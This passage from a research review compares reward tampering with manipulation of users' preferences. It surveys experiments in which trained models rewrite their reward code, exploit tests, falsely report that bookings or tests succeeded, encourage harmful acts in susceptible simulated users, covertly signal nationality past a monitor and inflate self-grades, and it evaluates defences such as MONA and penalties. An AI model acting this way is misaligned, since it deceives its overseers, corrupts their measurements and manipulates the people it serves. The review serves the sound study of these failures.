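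Carroll and colleagues argue that designers can't avoid the decision by making Bob's cognitive state part of the state of the world and using a single reward function that takes it into account. Doing so, they say, either amounts to adopting the real-time objective or leaves open how to score a step when the two Bobs disagree. They also prove that once the designers have settled on a way to score whole histories, an ordinary Markov decision process can represent the same problem.

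This proof suggests that the choice of a standard separates the two failures. Until someone makes that choice, a causal analysis can't show whether changing Bob is a failure. Afterwards, the standard is as fixed as $\Theta_*$, and a system that changes Bob to get unintended reward is tampering in the ordinary sense. The remedies from the tampering literature then apply again, but they work less well on people, because a system can change a person's taste just by serving them well, whereas it would rarely rewrite a program just by vacuuming.

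### Rules for acceptable change

Recent work focuses on this choice of standard. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) criticizes alignment methods for often relying on a single snapshot of people's preferences, and recommends following the same people over time. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) extends the question from one user to a population whose values drift.

In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) reply to Carroll and colleagues that ParetoUD would often recommend inaction, and that influence on people's preferences is natural and unavoidable. They would let a system pursue its best estimate of a person's well-being, but only through policies that respect limits on how it may change that person.

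One limit is on conflict between a person's immediate wants, practical goals, sense of who she is and deeper values. The system must keep the total conflict over time within a set tolerance. The limit seems sensible, but the measures Kanwal and Tran suggest don't specify which side should change. Suppose Alice has asked an assistant to help her eat healthily, and later asks it for fast food. The assistant could reduce the conflict by helping her keep her resolution or by soothing her worries about her health.

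Another limit, which Kanwal and Tran call reflective endorsement, requires that the person not be too dissatisfied when she looks back from her final state. Taken alone, this has the same weakness as the final objective, because Influenced Bob looks back on a steady supply of conspiracy theories and would change nothing. They also want limits on manipulation and on how far a system may shift someone's beliefs, and in Bob's case those limits would have to rule out that influence. Their proposal is a mathematical sketch without experiments, and someone would still have to set the tolerances.

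*Who's in Charge?* (2026), which looks for signs of disempowerment in real conversations with chatbots, has more practical criteria. It doesn't count a change of view as distortion if the user reflected on the chatbot's perspective, integrated it thoughtfully and feels that the new view is authentically theirs. Because the user must have reflected, the criteria cover how the change came about as well as whether the person is happy with it. They might therefore count a viewer's new love of thrillers as distortion if she drifted into it without ever thinking about it, even if she now sincerely loves them.

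## What trained systems show

If reward tampering and corrupted value learning were the same failure, a system that learned one should become more prone to the other, and a remedy that removed one should at least reduce the other. Experiments on trained systems can test both predictions, though most test only part of one prediction.

### From flattery to editing the reward

In 2024, Denison and colleagues trained language models on a series of tasks that were increasingly open to gaming, starting with flattery. The models sometimes rewrote their own reward function in environments not used in training, though they had never been trained to do so. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) put the rate at under 1%. They add that the tampering persisted after the models were retrained on behaviour without gaming,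 and after they were trained to be harmless.

The behaviour transferred from pleasing a person to editing code, as the single-failure view predicts. But the models had practised other kinds of gaming in between, so flattery alone may not have been enough. Retraining that discouraged the gaming didn't eliminate the tampering, which counts against a shared remedy. Uuk and colleagues are mainly uncertain whether models would tamper without such an artificial curriculum.

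Transfer is easier to produce between similar tasks. *Countdown-Code* (2026) found that small language models trained on tasks where they could exploit the tests later exploited the tests in HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems. One model's exploitation rate rose from 4% to 41%.

In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) tested how far a habit of cheating spreads. They trained gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, in coding environments where cheating earned reward. They then gave it problems whose tests contradict the instructions, so it could pass only by cheating. Its cheating rate rose from 3% to 38% on one set of these problems, but only slightly on another.

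The rate of exploitation also rose only slightly on text tasks with an obvious loophole, such as writing a thank-you note that the grader scores by counting words like "grateful". The model already exploited those loopholes often, which may have left less room for an increase. Still, the behavior spread unevenly between coding tasks and hardly at all to these text tasks, so the results are weak evidence that learning to edit a test file leads a model to manipulate people.

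### Learning to manipulate users

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens when the ratings come from people the model can influence. The researchers repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by language models. The model behaved well in nearly all conversations at first, but learned harmful strategies within a few rounds.

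The strategies correspond to different failures. In one kind of conversation, the chatbot tried to book a trip, but its booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. The chatbot learned to say that the booking had succeeded. This is like putting a picture of a diamond in front of a camera, because the user wouldn't have approved if she had known that the booking had failed.

In another kind of case, users told the chatbot that they badly wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and it learned to encourage them. These users would have approved even with full information, so the chatbot was gaming a flawed standard.

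In the conversations that came closest to changing a person, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. If the chatbot persuaded them, they had a good experience and rated the rest of the conversation higher. The chatbot learned to leave out the risks. Williams and colleagues concede that this set-up is unrealistic.

Harmful behaviour that the chatbot learned in one kind of conversation often carried over to others. But none of the conversations gave it access to the system that recorded its ratings, so the experiments can't show whether a manipulative chatbot would also edit a file.

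The chatbot also learned to target susceptible users. In the conversations about harmful desires, Williams and colleagues made only 2% of users susceptible and gave each user a short background description. The chatbot encouraged the susceptible users and gave the others sensible advice. This behaviour is hard to find by testing a model on average users.

Attempts to remove the manipulation had mixed results. Adding ordinary safety examples, up to three-quarters of the training data, did little to reduce it but improved the model's scores on safety benchmarks. In the booking conversations, using a second language model to discard harmful conversations before training stopped the chatbot from learning to lie. The chatbot instead learned to talk users out of the trip, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather.

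The filter for false information therefore led the chatbot to try to change what the user wanted. It blocked the more obvious way to avoid a bad rating, but the chatbot still gained by avoiding one. This is a direct example of one failure replacing another, although only with simulated users.

### Comparing failures in the same models

In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) tested the same models in eight settings, some involving code and some involving simulated people. In one coding setting, a test has the wrong expected answer, and the model can either write code that passes the test or report the mistake.

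In the customer service setting, the model is supposed to send every customer a link for rating the conversation, but it can leave the link out when a customer is angry. It then chooses whose opinion will count, much as the child does by choosing which parent to ask, but it doesn't falsify any ratings or change anyone's opinion.

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also compared four pairs of open-weight models before and after reinforcement learning that improved their reasoning. Gaming increased in all four pairs, by between 32% and 170%. The average increase was 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others. The training had included mathematics and coding problems, so gaming seems to have spread beyond the tasks where the models might have learned it, but much more weakly.

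These figures are a limited comparison of the two failures. The 43% is an average over five settings, including a sales quota and multiple-choice questions, so it doesn't measure manipulation. None of the coding settings measured whether the model rewrote its grader. Before the extra training, some models also couldn't get far enough in the harder settings to cheat, so part of the increase reflects greater ability.

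The different kinds of gaming also did not always rise and fall together. Every model gamed more overall when it had more room to reason, but each gamed less in at least one setting. With more reasoning, for example, Claude models logged fewer invalid sales to meet a quota, while OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro logged more.

*RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu and Cohen, 2026) tested whether blocking one kind of cheating also blocks another. The agents had to improve a machine learning model and could cheat by editing the code that scored it or by training on the test data. The table shows the results for scripted agents that tried both.

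| Defence | Editing the scoring code | Training on the test data |
|---|---|---|
| None | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Score with a protected copy of the code | Fails | Succeeds |
| Block access to test data during training | Succeeds | Fails |
| Both defences | Fails | Fails |

The outcome was the same in every run, which is unsurprising because each defence protects only one of the two things. It still shows that designers need more than one defence, even when both kinds of cheating involve files in the same folder.

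Agents without a script tried to edit the scoring code in about half of their runs and never used the test data. That rate combines two kinds of agent, so one kind may have tried in nearly every run and the other in almost none. The language models were small, and some of their edits may have been clumsy rather than strategic, although the scores they reported were well above the true ones.

### Training that ignores later rewards

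A single remedy tested against several failures gives a better comparison. *MONA* tests its short-sighted training in this way. At step $i$, a MONA agent maximises only

$$r^I(s_i, a_i) + r^A(s_i, a_i),$$

where $r^I$ is the reward for the current step and $r^A$ is the overseer's forward-looking approval.

An agent that maximises all its future reward has a control incentive for every state and reward from step $i$ onwards. *MONA* proves that a MONA agent has this incentive only for the state, reward and approval at step $i$, so it can still gain by making a bad action look promising to the overseer.

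The test of sensor tampering is a gridworld with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The designers want the agent to push one box into the hole, and the episode ends when the camera sees this happen. The agent earns 1 for each box it pushes in and loses 0.01 per step. It can earn almost twice as much by blocking the camera with one box, pushing the other in unseen, and then pushing in the first.

Agents that planned far enough ahead blocked the camera. The MONA agent pushed in one box and stopped, because blocking the camera brought it no immediate reward or approval. Its overseer had an advantage, though, because the approval came from a policy that already did the task properly. When random errors made the approval less accurate, the agent had to plan somewhat further ahead to do the task reliably. Even with large errors, some planning horizons were long enough for the task but too short for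 the agent to learn to block the camera.

Two further experiments used a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash. In one, the model wrote tests for a programming problem, then earned reward for code that passed them. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but very easy tests, and its code did badly on a separate set of proper tests. With MONA, it earned less reward but wrote better code. This experiment is the most like manipulable learning, because the model helps set the standard it then has to meet.

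In the other test, the model had to rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decide on the loan using only its rewritten version. In the data, nationality perfectly predicted the right decision, and a monitor penalised any mention of it. With ordinary training, the model learned to hint at nationality through its tone, describing the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. With MONA, its decisions didn't depend on nationality.

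The protection failed when the approval depended on results. In one version of the loan test, a fixed copy of the model made the decision, and the approval depended on whether that decision was right. The model learned to signal the applicant's nationality to the copy. By the same reasoning, the film assistant's overseer couldn't safely score a recommendation by how happy the viewer was a month later.

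MONA can therefore address both failures, but only when they take more than one step. It should remove the later gain from a month of thrillers or from blocking a camera. It doesn't help if the agent overwrites the rating for its current action or flatters a user in a single reply. *MONA* names such flattery as a problem the method can't solve. Decoupled approval works against some immediate forms of tampering, but only if they affect every query equally.

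The chatbot experiments illustrate the same division. The conversations about harmful desires lasted a single reply, so MONA wouldn't have removed the chatbot's reason to encourage those desires. In the conversations with undecided users, part of the gain came from a better rating for the next reply, and MONA should remove that part. Neither set of experiments tests this prediction.

### Models that grade themselves

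Some training methods have a language model evaluate its own work. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2026) tests what happens when that evaluation becomes the reward.

They first prove a result much like the one about the REWIRE action: tampering is the best policy if it always gives the maximum reward and honest work can't. The first assumption holds exactly for a model that can give itself the maximum reward.

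Africa and Ting trained two small language models to do arithmetic, judge the tone of film reviews and summarise news articles. In both conditions, the model answered and then graded its own answer. That grade was the model's reward in the first condition, while in the second the reward came from an external measure of the answer. The prompts were the same, so any difference in the grades came from the reward.

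On summarisation, the models' average grade for their own work exceeded the true score by about 0.92 when the grade set the reward, and by about 0.55 when it didn't. Cutting the link between grade and reward therefore reduced the inflation by about 0.37. The remaining 0.55 was overconfidence, which the models showed even when they gained nothing from it. On the other two tasks, where right and wrong are clearer, models hardly overrated themselves when their grades didn't set the reward.

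The models that set their own reward also summarised poorly. One scored about 0.05, against 0.20 for the same model with external rewards. But nothing in the self-reward condition rewarded a good summary, so the low score doesn't show that the model gave up the task to tamper. The other model still got 75% of its arithmetic right while inflating its grades.

The 0.55 is as informative as the 0.92 for the comparison with value learning. A causal diagram of the second condition has no path from the grade to the reward, so it correctly rules out an incentive to inflate the grade. But a designer who relied on those grades to learn what the model had achieved would still be badly misled.

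### A satisfaction signal with a reset action

An agent may also respond to an opportunity to tamper in ways its incentives don't predict. In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) trained agents to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The agents earned reward for reaching the goal and for relieving three artificial needs that grew over time: to explore, to pick things up and to open doors.

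If $h_1$, $h_2$ and $h_3$ are the sizes of the needs, the total drive is $D(h) = h_1^2 + h_2^2 + h_3^2$, and the reward for relieving them at step $t$ is

$$D(h_t) - D(h_{t+1}).$$

Over an episode, the rewards for reducing the drive add up to the drive at the start minus the drive at the end. Each need starts at 0.5, so the agent can earn at most $3 \times 0.5^2 = 0.75$ this way. Reaching the goal quickly earns nearly 1, so tampering might seem harmless.

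Metoyer then gave the agents an action that reset all three needs to zero, which is a form of input tampering. Across several settings, the agents learned the task in 71 of 80 runs without the reset action and in 2 of 80 with it. In a second task, they succeeded in all 20 runs without the action and in none with it.

The reward gave the trained agents no reason to abandon the task. On every layout Metoyer sampled, an agent could earn at least 1.46 by resetting its needs once or twice and also reaching the goal, but the trained agents earned about 0.7. Their actions stayed close to random, and when needs grew slowly they used the reset less often than a random agent would. It is more accurate to say that the reset prevented them from learning the task than that they preferred tampering.

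Charging for the reset solved the problem:

| Price per reset | Runs that learned the task | Median share of steps spent resetting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 20 | 6.1% |
| 0.01 | 3 of 20 | 4.3% |
| 0.1 | 20 of 20 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 20 of 20 | 0% |

Metoyer had predicted that a penalty of 0.1 wouldn't be enough. The penalty works partly because it is deducted from the task reward, which the reset can't restore. If it were written into a reward function that the agent could replace, the agent could remove it. The designers also have to know which action to penalize. That is easy for a button, but for the film assistant they would have to penalize recommendations that change the viewer's taste.

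The same study compares tampering with gaming. Without the reset action, some agents kept dropping and picking up the key, because each pick-up relieved a need. This gaming happened in 9 of 20 runs at one rate of need growth. It stopped completely when Metoyer turned off a step in the training algorithm that rescales its estimates of how good each action was. The same change did not make tampering harmless, since agents with the reset action available still failed to learn the task in all 20 runs.

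### Learned habits and incentives

An incentive is a property of the task and the agent's objective. If an agent can raise its reward by editing a grader, there is a causal path from its action through the grader to its reward, whether or not anyone has trained it to flatter people. Even if training on flattery makes the agent more likely to edit the grader, it doesn't change that path. Transfer between failures is therefore evidence of a shared learned habit, such as looking for whatever produces the score. Neither transfer nor its absence shows whether the failures have the same causal structure.

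Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, describe flattery, manipulating a judge and rewriting tests as escalating levels of one mechanism, in which a model exploits the gap between a simplified score and what people want. This framework is useful for organising the field, but measurements suggest a weaker connection between these behaviours.

In both failures, models argue that their harmful behavior is acceptable. Williams and colleagues found that their chatbot's written reasoning nearly always justified manipulation as good for the user. Khursheed and colleagues saw similar reasoning after training models to answer harmful requests disguised as mathematics problems. Some of these models had first learned a written set of rules, including one against causing harm. In 92% of their harmful answers, they argued that the rules didn't apply, for example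 because a home-made blade was only a small weapon. The same model without the rules argued this way in 34% of its harmful answers.

The rules also prohibited gaming evaluations in general, rather than exploiting any particular grader. Models with the rules still learned to cheat on coding tasks when training rewarded cheating, even if the training also rewarded following the rules. But they continued to cheat less than the original model on the text tasks with obvious loopholes.

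Anthropic researchers reported in 2025 that models which learned to cheat in the company's real training environments also became misaligned more broadly. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, looked for the same effect outside such environments. In reply to a reader, they agreed that the rates of misalignment were low and the margins of error fairly wide.

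Most of these experiments deliberately made cheating easy by offering a reset button, a self-awarded grade, an editable scoring file, or a problem with no honest solution. Such settings are useful for comparing remedies, but the cheating rates are weak evidence of how often a deployed system would cheat. The evidence about effects on people is weaker still because the experiments used simulated users. A simulated user that gives a higher rating after being persuaded to smoke has no values that could change.

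An experiment on a model's internal state separates habit from incentive most clearly. In *Breaking Bad*, Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026) had language models write stories about everyday tasks going well or badly, none involving cheating. They compared a model's internal activity on the two kinds of story and found a pattern that represents a task going badly. In Qwen3.6-27B, this pattern grew stronger over the ten turns before the model edited a test it had been told to leave alone, and faded afterwards.

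They then weakened the pattern directly while the model worked on an impossible coding problem. Its cheating rate fell from 97% to 39%, although the problem, the tests and the benefit of passing them stayed the same. The model still recognised that the tests were impossible, but spent longer trying honest fixes. On another problem, strengthening the pattern raised cheating from 41% to 87%. The link was less clear in gpt-oss-20b, where the pattern was as strong in runs that failed honestly as in runs that cheated.

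Weakening the pattern further stopped the cheating on the first problem, but the model lost the ability to recognise its own failures. In 13 of 20 runs it repeatedly reported that the tests had passed, even right after receiving a message that they had failed.
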